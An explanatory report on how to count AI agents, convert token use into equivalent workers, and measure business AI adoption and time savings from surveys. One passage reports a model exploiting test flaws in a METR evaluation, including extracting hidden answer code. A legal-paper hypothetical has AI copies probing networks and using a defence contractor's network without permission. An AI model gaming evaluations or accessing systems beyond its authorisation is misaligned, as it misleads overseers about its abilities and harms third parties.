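Some companies now keep registers of their agents. Microsoft sells one called Agent 365, which records each agent's owner, where it was built and whether it is in use. In March 2026, Microsoft announced in *Introducing the First Frontier Suite built on Intelligence + Trust* that tens of millions of agents had appeared in the register within two months.

Microsoft's figures for its own staff suggest that many such agents do very little. The company had more than 500,000 agents, which gave employees about 65,000 responses a day, an average of about one response per agent every eight days. Some agents may do work that doesn't count as a response to an employee. But Redmond Channel Partner reports that the register includes agents that are unused, duplicated or without an owner, so 500,000 is the number of configured agents and a poor estimate of how many are running.

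The register has gaps as well as idle entries. It had no feature for bringing in agents from other companies' clouds until May 2026, when Microsoft released one in preview (Microsoft, 2026). Windows Central's *Microsoft doubles down on agentic AI* notes that the often-quoted figure of 1.3 billion agents by 2028 comes from a Microsoft-sponsored forecast by the research firm IDC. Microsoft charges $15 per user per month for Agent 365, so it gains if customers expect to have many agents to manage.

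Public registers count different kinds of things as agents. HOL's *State of AI Agents* (2026) counted 104,504 agents across 15 registers in March 2026. The total includes 16,510 entries from PulseMCP, a directory of tools for agents, 14,436 accounts on Moltbook, a social network for agents, and thousands of listings from cryptocurrency projects. It also includes 535 entries from OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. Developers choose whether to list an agent, so the total mostly reflects how popular the registers are.

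The AI Agent Index, by contrast, is careful but covers very little. Staufer and colleagues started with 95 candidates and kept the 30 that met their criteria at the end of 2025. They left out agents that companies use only internally and those for a single field, such as law. Microsoft's Copilot Studio is one entry, although customers use it to build their own agents, which Microsoft's register lists separately. The Index's website still had the 2025 edition in June 2026. The Index is a good source on what agents can do and how openly their developers document them, but it was never meant to measure how many are running.

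### Identifiers and web traffic

Outsiders could count agents more easily if each one carried an identifier. Of the 30 products in the Index, seven publish a fixed name and a range of internet addresses that websites can use to recognise them, and six imitate a person's browser. At the end of 2025, only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, so websites could check where they came from. Meta's agent Muse, from September 2026, also signs its requests, according to Search Engine Journal's *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees*.

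This kind of signature identifies the product, and a million copies can share it. *The Agentic Web* (Raskar and Gorskikh, 2026) describes Project NANDA, which goes further by giving independently operated agents signed identity records so they can find and check one another. HOL counted 2,702 agents in its register.

Researchers have also tested whether an agent is recognisable from its behaviour. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) proposes launching an agent many times from the same prompt, asking each copy about its name or role, and scoring how closely the answers match the expected identity. The score is useful for checking that a product behaves consistently, but it doesn't help with counting, because copies that give the same answer are harder to tell apart.

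Without identifiers, analysts look for agents in web traffic, and the result depends heavily on what they include. In *Content Independence Day, one year on*, written for the network company Cloudflare, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear say that "agent traffic" has pushed the non-human share of internet traffic above 50%. But much of this traffic comes from crawlers, which are programs that copy web pages in bulk. Of the crawler requests that Cloudflare could classify in June 2026, 52% were for training AI models.

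In *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*, Packer (2026) counted only AI assistants that browse and act on a person's behalf. They made up 0.2% of 9.8 million visitors over 30 days, or about 20,000, while bots of all kinds made up 44% of traffic. Packer's company sells software for detecting agents and would benefit more from a high number, which makes his low number more believable.

The security company DataDome's figures have a similar gap. Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026) reports that DataDome counted nearly 25 billion "AI agent" requests in the third quarter of 2026, including those from crawlers. Browsers operated by agents made 58.2 million requests in September, about 0.7% of the quarter's monthly average.

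Agents' own traffic is growing very fast from this low base. In October 2026, the security company HUMAN recorded eight times as many agent requests as in August, not counting crawlers. Muse sent 59% of the October requests, and without Muse the increase was a little over threefold. These figures depend on which websites a company protects. In September, HUMAN recorded more requests from Muse than from ChatGPT Agent, while DataDome recorded the most from ChatGPT's cloud browser.

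None of these figures is a count of agents, because one agent may load a single page or several hundred. Many agents, including coding agents that work on a company's own files, never visit a public website. Web traffic is also a poor guide to where an agent's user is. In a sample of Muse's requests, 99.3% came from cloud infrastructure, and PPC Land reports that bot traffic is concentrated in regions with many data centres, such as North Holland. If a shopper in France uses an agent that runs in a Dutch data centre, its visits appear to come from the Netherlands.

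### Whether the number matters

Better data could close some of these gaps, but a headcount may be the wrong thing to measure. A new copy of an agent costs almost nothing to start and may exist for only a few minutes. One copy working for about five hours could have done the job that took 51 copies, so the operator decides how many agents there are. If a government taxed or capped agents by number, operators would give each one more work.

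*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the difficulty of counting agents with a hypothetical case set in 2030. A household asks Claude to speed up its internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a service that runs on a GPT model and sends out small Qwen models to probe nearby networks. Three months later, the FBI visits the household because it has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Claude and its copies could be counted as one agent or eighteen. The Qwen models no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the copy that approved the connection.

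Arbel and colleagues, two law professors and a philosopher, reply that the law needs to identify agents even if counting them is difficult. They distinguish two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity links each action to the person or company responsible for it. This requires good records but not a count of the agents, because the owner is responsible for their actions whether there was one agent or eighteen.

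"Thick" identity distinguishes AI agents from one another, so that the law can penalize the right one when no human could reasonably have prevented the harm. Arbel and colleagues would distinguish agents by their goals. They would count copies that pursue the same goal as one agent, because punishing one copy achieves nothing if the others carry on with its plan. But nobody can observe a model's goals directly, and two copies may behave alike for different reasons.

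Their solution is a new type of company, the "A-corp", which AI systems would run and named humans would own. The AI in charge could use the company's secure digital key to issue limited permits to its helpers. One helper might be allowed to spend up to $100 and another only to read network settings. A bank would check the permit without needing to know whether two helpers were the same agent.

This would solve much of the thin problem if governments made it compulsory, and Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption would not be enough. Their solution to the thick problem is more speculative, because no A-corp exists yet to test it. They expect A-corps whose AIs work against each other to waste their money and fail, so that those with coherent goals remain.

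To assign responsibility, a government needs a register of configured agents with a named owner and a list of permissions for each, but it doesn't need to count copies. For coordination, the number of agents running at once matters. A thousand agents running for one hour use the same 1,000 agent-hours as one agent running for a thousand hours, but they can send a thousand applications to a public office in the same minute, while the single agent's work is spread over about six weeks, which gives staff time to notice.

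Copies of one model can also fail together. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the products in their Index rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a fault in one of these could affect many apparently separate agents on the same day. To judge either risk, a government would need to know the peak number of agents running at once for each operator and each model, and most of that information is in the companies' logs.

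## Converting AI use into equivalent human workers

A labour ministry will want to compare AI use with a workforce, whether the government counts tokens or agents. The usual unit is the worker equivalent, the number of people it would take to do the same work. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that companies like OpenAI had enough hardware for about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. OpenAI has since released several generations of models, so the figure is out of date, but the calculation still illustrates the assumptions that any such conversion requires.

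### How Epoch AI reached seven million

The calculation is a single division:

worker equivalents = tokens per day ÷ tokens that match one person's working day

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's daily tokens in two ways. One began with computing power. OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used 44% of them, or some 480,000, to run finished models. At full 8-bit speed, these chips would perform 8.3 × 10^25 operations a day. Epoch AI assumed that they reached only 5% to 30% of full speed, and settled on about 10^25 operations a day. It also guessed that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, used 50 to 300 billion parameters per token, so each token would take 100 to 600 billion operations. Dividing the daily operations by the operations per token gives about 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

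The other method started from the number of messages. ChatGPT handled 451 million a day in June 2024 and 2.6 billion a day a year later, and on that trend it would reach 4 billion by September 2025. At an average of 4,000 tokens each, that is 16 trillion tokens a day. Adding a quarter for business customers who use the models through an API brings the total to 20 trillion. The 4,000-token average is an assumption. Most replies that users see are far shorter, so much of it would have to be hidden reasoning.

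Epoch AI combined the two estimates into a median of 19 trillion. The estimate based on messages is near the bottom of the range based on computing power. OpenAI may have had unused chips, since the computing-power range reflects capacity rather than actual use, or some of the guesses may be wrong.

The number of tokens equivalent to a day of human work is harder to estimate, and Epoch AI again tried two methods. The first uses the speed at which people think, around 380 words a minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens over eight hours. The second uses the number of tokens an AI model needs to do the same work. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, so an eight-hour day would be equivalent to 0.8 to 8 million tokens.

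| Rate of exchange | Tokens per working day | Workers matched by 19 trillion tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed | 240,000 | about 80 million |
| Software tasks, low token use | 800,000 | 24 million |
| Software tasks, high token use | 8 million | 2.4 million |

The combined median of 7 million equivalent workers is close to the middle of the range estimated from software tasks. The top of the 90% interval is 750 times the bottom, so the estimate is consistent with both a workforce the size of a single city's and one larger than the European Union's.

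The 7 million figure measures working days of output per calendar day. Data centres run all week, so matching that output would take nearly 10 million employees working five days a week. The estimate also goes out of date quickly. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents and used roughly half of them for inference. With every other assumption unchanged, Epoch AI's method would then have given almost 13 million.

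### Dividing compute by a brain

An older method skips tokens and divides a company's computing power by that of a human brain, which Epoch AI estimates at 10^15 operations per second. A brain running day and night would perform 8.6 × 10^19 operations a day, so a company performing 10^25 operations a day would match about 116,000 workers. Counting only an eight-hour shift per worker, which is the fairer comparison with the token method, raises the estimate to about 350,000.

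Nobody knows how many operations a brain performs, but even an exact figure would not fix the method, because the result doesn't depend on what the AI can do. If a developer releases a model that finishes twice as many tasks on the same chips, or one that finishes none, the estimated number of equivalent workers stays the same.

### Are the tokens and tasks comparable?

The token method at least starts from something the models produce. Converting tokens into workers is valid only if the tokens in the total are worth as much as those used to set the exchange rate, the rest of the work resembles the tasks used to set it, and failures have minor consequences. Reading the result as a number of jobs also requires assuming that AI can do a whole job. Epoch AI rejects that reading and limits its estimate to tasks that AI can already perform.

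The amount of human work done per token varies even within one model and one kind of work, as the tenfold range for GPT-5's software tasks shows. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens to translate a text than a person would, if human tokens are estimated from thinking speed. New models also change the rate. On OpenAI's own test of professional projects, GPT-6.2 Astra wrote 22% fewer tokens than the model before it and scored 6.2 percentage points higher, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). A ministry that kept the old rate after such a change would count 100 workers for tokens that now do the work of 128.

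The premise about tasks is even weaker. The lower exchange rate comes from programming problems, but Epoch AI applied it to all of ChatGPT's traffic. Many of those 4 billion daily messages had nothing to do with work. A request for a soup recipe, for example, does not replace eight minutes of anyone's labour.

### METR's time horizon

The timed software tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR uses them to calculate a model's time horizon, which measures how difficult a task the model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which an agent is expected to succeed with a given reliability, usually 50% or 80%.

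METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, of which there are over a hundred, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that the curve relates success to the logarithm of the human time, which is equivalent to this formula:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

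Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which the chance of success is one half), and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of h.

GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. If b is 1, it would succeed at about 70% of one-hour tasks but only 22% of eight-hour ones. Epoch AI built its working day from eight separate one-hour tasks, which are much easier for the model than a single problem that takes all day. METR makes the same distinction, treating a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

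The horizon measures task length by the time a person would need, not by how long an agent can work by itself. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may need only half an hour for a task that takes a person two hours.

METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even its enlarged test set had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives Mythos Preview's horizon at 80% success as 4 hours. Cheating also makes the measurements less reliable. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited flaws in the test more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software.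 In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such runs.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's results on 20 November. They added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Judgment lagged behind coding, and when models designed new tests for AI, METR's staff considered none of them useful.

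Other analysts have extrapolated horizons for the strongest models of late 2026. Naam cites one estimate of 30 to 40 hours, from the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, but thinks such figures are badly misleading about real work. Data that OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AI show 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Horizons projected from general capability scores are much longer, at about six hours for Google (41 times as long) and nine hours for OpenAI (33 times).

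Part of this gap depends on whose time is used to measure the length of a task. METR's professionals start each task without knowing the project, as a new employee would, and a specialist who knows it may be up to ten times as fast. A task that counts as two hours in METR's set could therefore count as 12 minutes at OpenAI. But correcting for a factor of ten still leaves a three- to fourfold gap. METR's tasks also have a clear goal and a result that a program can check. The companies' figures are the better guide for converting tokens into workers because they come from work that somebody wanted done, although an AI laboratory is not a typical workplace.

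### Failures and the time it takes to find them

An hour of a software engineer's time costs $50 to $100, and Epoch AI put the token cost of GPT-5 doing the same work at $1 to $10. If half of all attempts fail and the agent retries until it succeeds, the average token cost rises to $2 to $20, which is still well below the cost of the engineer's time.

Trying again doesn't always work, however. According to METR, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of tasks close to its horizon, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone also has to notice the failure. METR uses programs to do this automatically, but in most offices a person has to check. If the engineer spends 15 minutes checking the result, that costs $12.50 to $25, more than the tokens.

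When nobody checks AI-generated work before passing it on, whoever receives it has to deal with its faults. *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) reports a survey of 1,150 American workers by the coaching company BetterUp and a Stanford laboratory. In the previous month, 40% had received poor AI-generated work that they or a colleague then had to redo. A token count would record both the poor work and any AI help in redoing it as output.

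### Tests on whole pieces of work

Jones's article was mainly about a test in which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety gave agents real freelance projects in fields such as product design and data analysis. The best agent produced work that a reasonable client would accept on 2.5% of the projects. This result and the estimate of 7 million digital workers both date from October 2025. They are compatible, because a model can be very productive at hour-long programming tasks and still fail at nearly every complete project.

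Models are much better since then, but whole projects remain difficult for them. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, which has 91 tasks from projects that last several weeks, with the information scattered across thousands of emails, chat messages and data files. Claude Fable 5, the best model in the test, met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. That standard is strict, since a report that misses one criterion out of twenty may still be useful.

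Epoch AI has tried the most direct approach by giving models its own employees' work. One of its researchers had earlier tried to hand over his own tasks in *How close is AI to taking my job?*, and argued that people in many occupations should run such trials regularly. The full version, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026), compared six models with the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff and found that none met it on any task.

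GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% when graded by hand against the standard, although the two are about level on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stay with their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the findings that mattered. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem for using AI to check work.

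Hong's results could support very different worker counts. If only work that meets the employee standard counts, the models were equivalent to zero workers. If partial credit counts, Fable 5.2 did about four-fifths of the work. If the models are compared with a contractor, the answer depends on the task. Epoch AI is a small research organisation with unusual work, so these answers would not apply to a tax office, but a tax office could run the same test.

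### China's tokens as workers

Applying Epoch AI's rates to China's official token count shows how badly the method can fail. At the June 2026 count of 500 trillion tokens a day, China's AI systems would be doing the work of 60 million to 2 billion people, and the upper figure exceeds the country's population.

| Tokens counted | Tokens a day | At 240,000 per working day | At 0.8 million | At 8 million |
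|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, by CAICT's figure | 500 trillion | 2.1 billion | 625 million | 63 million |
| All, by CCID's figure | 175 trillion | 729 million | 219 million | 22 million |
| Output, if it is a tenth of CAICT's figure | 50 trillion | 208 million | 63 million | 6 million |
| Output, if it is a hundredth of CAICT's figure | 5 trillion | 21 million | 6 million | 600,000 |

The first faulty premise is that the tokens are comparable. Epoch AI was estimating the tokens that GPT-5 generates, but China's total appears to also include everything the models read, often the same text repeatedly. When an agent re-reads a contract at each of 20 steps, output can be less than 1% of the total. Nobody has published the output share for China, and the estimate of equivalent workers would be ten times higher if that share were a tenth than if it were a hundredth.

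The models differ too. China's chips do not have enough computing power to process all of this traffic with models as large as GPT-5, so much of it must either be stored text or go through smaller models. Smaller models may need more attempts to do the same work, if they can do it at all.

The tasks also differ. Some of China's tokens encode images and video, and a rate from programming tasks is meaningless for that work. The series does not record whether any of the tokens led to a finished task, so it cannot be used to account for failures or whole jobs. The table is useful only for showing why none of its numbers should be published.

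### A world estimate from 2026

*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, an essay from early 2026, starts with the worker instead of the tokens. Its digital employee is an agent that writes 100 tokens a second for 40 hours a week, or 2.88 million in an eight-hour day. This falls well within Epoch AI's range for software tasks. The essay then asks how many of these the world could support, in three ways:

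- From chips: 6 million H200s or their equivalent, 60% of them used for inference, with every eight chips supporting 15 employees, gives about 6.8 million.
- From revenue: $90 billion a year would pay for 5 to 11 million employees at the prices of leading models, with a midpoint of about 8 million.
- From electricity: 10 gigawatts at 650 watts per employee gives 15.4 million.

The essay concludes that chips are the limit and that the world could support about 6.8 million. Epoch AI's figure of 7 million is close only by coincidence, because it covers a single company a few months earlier.

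All three results assume that a useful employee needs 100 tokens a second, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. If an employee needed only 50, each result would roughly double. The chip-based method also counts only employees working at the same moment. Because the chips can run all 168 hours of the week, they could supply about 28 million employees working 40 hours a week. The starting figure of 6 million chips is also low. About 16 million H100-equivalents were probably running at the end of 2025, although many of those were not running language models.

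Prices matter even more in the method based on revenue. At the price of DeepSeek V3.2, a cheap open-weight model, the same $90 billion would pay for 310 million digital employees. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* rejects this figure because the model is not capable enough. That judgment is sensible, but it determines the result. By November 2026, price was no longer a reliable sign of capability even among leading models. IBTimes UK reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra outscored Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work at about 5% of the estimated cost per task. For the same tasks, an estimate based on spending would count about 20 times as many workers for Fable 5.2 as for Astra, even though Fable 5.2 did slightly worse.

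The essay is more useful where it separates kinds of work. It estimates that an agent writing code or reports is 10 to 100 times as productive as a person without AI, while an agent clicking through ordinary office software is no faster than a person and often slower. On OSWorld, which tests the use of such software, the best agent succeeded at 72.7% of tasks and people at 72.4%, but agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps. By these figures, 6.8 million digital employees could do the work of anywhere from fewer than 6.8 million people to 680 million, depending on the task.

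### A better way to report the result

A single national total is therefore a bad idea. A statistical office could instead report worker equivalents separately for each type of task, and subtract the human time that AI work requires. Without AI, a person does the task. With AI, the person checks every attempt and redoes the failures. The difference is:

net worker equivalents = attempts per day × (success rate × human hours per task − checking hours per attempt) ÷ 8

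Suppose an AI system succeeds half the time at a task that takes a person an hour, and each attempt takes 15 minutes to check. Each attempt then saves 15 minutes on average, so accounting for failures and checking would reduce an estimate of 8 million workers to 2 million. If checking took 30 minutes, the system would save no time.

The table applies the formula to three types of task, with made-up numbers and a low and high value for each uncertain one.

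| Task | Attempts a day | Human hours per task | Success rate | Checking hours per attempt | Workers before failures and checking | Net workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice checks | 100,000 | 2 | 70% (60–80%) | 0.25 (0.15–0.5) | 25,000 | 14,400 (8,800 to 18,100) |
| Small software fixes | 50,000 | 1 | 80% (70–90%) | 0.3 (0.2–0.5) | 6,250 | 3,100 (1,300 to 4,400) |
| Two-day research reports | 10,000 | 16 | 3% (0–10%) | 2 (1–3) | 20,000 | −1,900 (−3,800 to 800) |

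A single total that ignored failures and checking would be about 51,000 workers, two-fifths of them writing research reports that take more time than they save. The formula underestimates the value of the reports if a flawed draft still saves the person some time, and its results are too high for every type of task if people miss some of the errors.

AI companies' logs could provide at least a rough count of attempts. To measure the success rates, the office would need experienced people in each occupation to grade a sample of real work, as Hong did, and to do so again when new models come into wide use.

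The time people spend checking AI output has to be measured by watching them work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that counted the hours people actively worked, but not the time the AI ran unattended. Participants had eight working hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model, and METR randomly assigned each of them one of two AI models. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The pilot doesn't show how long the task takes without AI. To measure that, a statistical office would have to add a group that works unaided and report whether its members were new to the work or knew it well, since experience alone can change the human hours by a factor of ten.

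## Measuring what AI work adds to the economy

The hours that AI saves add to a country's output only if people use them to produce something. A statistical office therefore has to keep four measures apart:

- adoption, the share of firms or workers that use AI at all;
- intensity, how much they use it, such as the share of working hours in which AI helps;
- time saved, the extra hours the same work would have taken without AI;
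- value added, a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms. Apart from some taxes and subsidies, the sum over all producers is gross domestic product (GDP).

The building firm with the invoice-checking agent shows how far these can diverge. Suppose its 50 employees work a total of 2,000 hours a week. The bookkeeper and four office colleagues use AI for 20 of those hours. Each week, the AI costs the firm €100 and saves these five employees 10 hours.

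| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Adoption, counting firms | The firm is a user |
| Adoption, counting workers | 5 of 50, or 10% |
| Intensity | 20 of 2,000 hours, or 1% |
| Time saved | 10 hours, or 0.5% of all hours |
| Value added | From −€100 to +€900 a week |

If the office staff go home early, the firm builds the same houses but buys €100 more from outside, so its value added falls by €100. If they spend the time on bids and win work worth €500 a week after materials, value added rises by €400. If the agent's letters recover €1,000 of overcharges, the firm gains €900, but its suppliers lose €1,000 and the AI company gains €100. GDP doesn't change unless the AI company is foreign, in which case it falls by €100.

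### What official surveys ask firms

The main American source is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. It samples about 1.2 million businesses with employees, split into six panels, according to a summary on the National Academies website. A different panel gets the questions every two weeks, so each business is asked once every twelve weeks. Only 10% to 15% reply, according to Goldschlag's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, a review of data sources for the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank. That still gives 20,000 to 30,000 replies a round.

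The U.S. Census Bureau has changed its question twice (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). Until autumn 2025 it asked whether the business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 it changed that phrase to "in any of its business functions". Because an executive order told federal agencies to adopt a new term for AI, the bureau has asked since 19 October 2026 about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI.

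The broader wording alone raised the measured share of firms using AI from about 10% to 17% (St. Louis Fed, *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*, 2026). The share was about 18% at the end of 2025 (Allen, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, 2026) and 19.8% in early May 2026 (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). By mid-October it had reached 24.6%.

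In the next round, the first in which the question mentioned "Super Intelligence", the share fell to 24.2%. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that "do not know" answers rose from 9.6% to 13.9% at the same time. Among businesses that gave a definite answer, the share using AI rose from 27.2% to 28.1%, so the drop isn't evidence that firms are giving up AI. The question also added examples, such as forecasting and pricing, which makes it harder to tell what caused the change.

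Each time the Census Bureau rewords its survey question, the new results are no longer directly comparable with the old ones. Ramp, a company that manages business expenses, supports the broader question in *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, but reports that a Census economist opposed it for this reason. The bureau could have avoided much of this problem by asking half of each panel the old question for a few rounds, which would have measured how much the new wording alone changed the answers.

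Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) runs a similar voluntary survey twice a month. In late October 2026, 9,628 of the 38,542 businesses sampled replied, or one in four, according to ABC Money's *ONS survey finds firms increasingly worried about cyber attacks, AI and energy* (2026). The ONS found that 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used at least one AI technology in June 2026, up from about 12% in September 2023.

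The British survey also tries to measure intensity of use, and the results are much less impressive. The average user had 1.6 types of AI technology in June, up from 1.4 in 2023, and only 10% of users said they used AI extensively. Large businesses were the most likely to be unsure, so the answers are least reliable for the firms with the most employees.

A separate British survey has a smaller sample but more questions about AI's effects. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) describes telephone interviews with 3,503 businesses between January and April 2026. ABC Money's *BCC says wider AI adoption could lift UK GDP more than 10%* (2026) reports that 32% used AI, double the share a year earlier. Half of the users reported productivity gains, generally modest ones, and 14% of businesses considered AI highly or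 critically important to their operations.

### Firms, workers and weights

In a hypothetical country with ten firms, nine have 10 employees each and no AI, and the tenth has 910 employees and uses it. If 200 people at the large firm use AI, the country's adoption rate can correctly be reported as 10% of firms, 91% when firms are weighted by number of employees, or 20% of workers.

The effect is large in real data too. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 18% of American firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, but 32% when they weighted firms by employment. The weighted figure is higher because large firms are more likely to use AI. By October 2026, about 41% of firms with at least 250 employees used it, compared with 23% of those with one to four.

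Surveys of workers usually produce higher figures than surveys of firms, partly because employees use tools their managers don't know about. In Allen's comparison, 41% of American workers used generative AI for work in November 2025. In March 2026, 55% had used some form of AI at work for at least one of 11 tasks, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026). Excluding the 30% of these users who had not used it in the previous week lowers the share to 38.5%, close to Allen's figure.

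The U.S. Census Bureau's worker figures come from a household survey it runs every two months. The June 2025 round sampled about 30,000 households, according to the bureau's *New Data Released From Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey* (2026). Gallup polled 23,717 employees in February 2026 and found that half used AI at work, but only 28% used it daily or weekly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* (2026).

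Differences in survey wording can also reverse an international comparison. American workers use AI more than European workers, yet surveys of firms long suggested the opposite. The St. Louis Fed traces this to the European survey, which covers 32 countries, lists eight AI technologies and asks about use for any purpose. In Europe, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it in production. Applying that ratio to the American production figure of 7% for early 2025 gives 34%, which would be among the highest rates in Europe.

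That explanation gets the direction right but probably overstates the size of the effect. The same projection gives 45% for October 2025, but the Census Bureau got 17% when it did ask about AI use in any business function. The St. Louis Fed suggests that more firms say yes when a survey lists specific technologies than when it asks a general question. If so, nobody yet knows how AI use on the two continents compares.

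Surveys of executives give the highest figures for AI use by firms. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of the firms used AI. Goldschlag puts the American share at 78%, but the survey's definition of AI-related technology includes robots and self-driving vehicles. Only 54% of the American firms used language models to generate text.

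| Who answers | What counts as use | When | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US firms | Producing goods or services | October 2025 | 10% | St. Louis Fed |
| US firms | Any business function | October 2026 | 24.6% | IBTimes UK |
| US firms, weighted by employment | Any business function | Winter 2025–26 | 32% | Bonney and colleagues |
| US workers | Generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% | Allen |
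| US workers | AI for any of 11 tasks | March 2026 | 55% | U.S. Census Bureau |
| UK firms with at least 10 employees | At least one AI technology | June 2026 | 35% | ONS |
| British workers | AI for work or education | May–June 2026 | 55% | ONS |

Survey respondents can also be unrepresentative. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 small-business owners, all of whom had been through the bank's own training programme.

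### From hours saved to full-time jobs

The Census Bureau asked workers who had used AI in the previous week how many more hours they would have needed without it. They answered in ranges, so estimating the total hours saved requires choosing a number for each range.

| Reported saving in the week | Share of users | Assumed hours each | Hours per 100 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI took extra time | 3% | −1 | −3 |
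| None | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Less than one hour | 25% | 0.5 | 12.5 |
| One to two hours | 31% | 1.5 | 46.5 |
| Three to four hours | 15% | 3.5 | 52.5 |
| More than four hours | 15% | 6 | 90 |

Of every 1,000 workers, 385 used AI in the week, and together they saved about 764 hours, an average of just under two hours per user. At 40 hours a week, that is equivalent to 19 full-time jobs, or 1.9% of the workforce. For the 151 million American workers in the Iceberg Index, it would be 2.9 million jobs.

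Nearly half of the hours come from the top band, which has no upper limit. Assuming 5 hours for that band instead of 6 gives 18 jobs per 1,000 workers, and assuming 10 hours gives 25. Asking the heaviest users a follow-up question would improve the estimate more than surveying a larger sample would.

An independent survey gives a similar result. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick, Blandin and Deming ask users the same kind of question and divide the time saved by the total hours worked by all employed adults aged 18 to 64. According to the St. Louis Fed, the share of hours saved has grown from 1.6% to 2.2%, and the share of hours in which workers use generative AI from 4.1% to 6.3%. At the latest figures, workers save about 21 minutes for each hour they use it.

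Nineteen jobs' worth of hours is not the same as 19 jobs. The survey also misses the work of unattended agents, because they have no user to report a saving. If an agent checks invoices overnight and the clerk who used to check them has left, nobody at the firm will report the hours saved. If such agents at these employers did work that would take people another 400 hours a week, the total would be 29 jobs' worth of hours instead of 19.

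A careful user will subtract the time spent checking an AI's draft from the time it saved, but can't subtract the time a colleague later spends correcting it. In an Epoch AI survey of 1,106 employed Americans, workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits and heavily reworked or mostly redid 5%. Even so, they reported saving time on only 37% of the tasks where AI did part of the work, and on 53% where it did most or all of it. If colleagues' corrections took 200 hours a week, they would offset five of the 19 jobs.

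Workers also spend some of the saved time on longer lunches or finishing early, which benefits them but adds nothing to output. If only half of the 764 hours went back into work, the estimate would fall by nearly ten jobs. With all three adjustments, the estimate is about 15 jobs, which is close to the original only because these hypothetical errors happen to offset one another.

Executives report much smaller effects than workers do. In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over the past three years. According to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, an October revision covers nearly 9,000 executives in seven countries, who estimated that AI had raised annual productivity growth by about 0.2 percentage points. Over three years that adds up to about 0.6%, roughly a quarter of the 2.2% of hours that American workers report saving.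 The two groups differ, so the ratio is only weak evidence of how much saved time turns into output.

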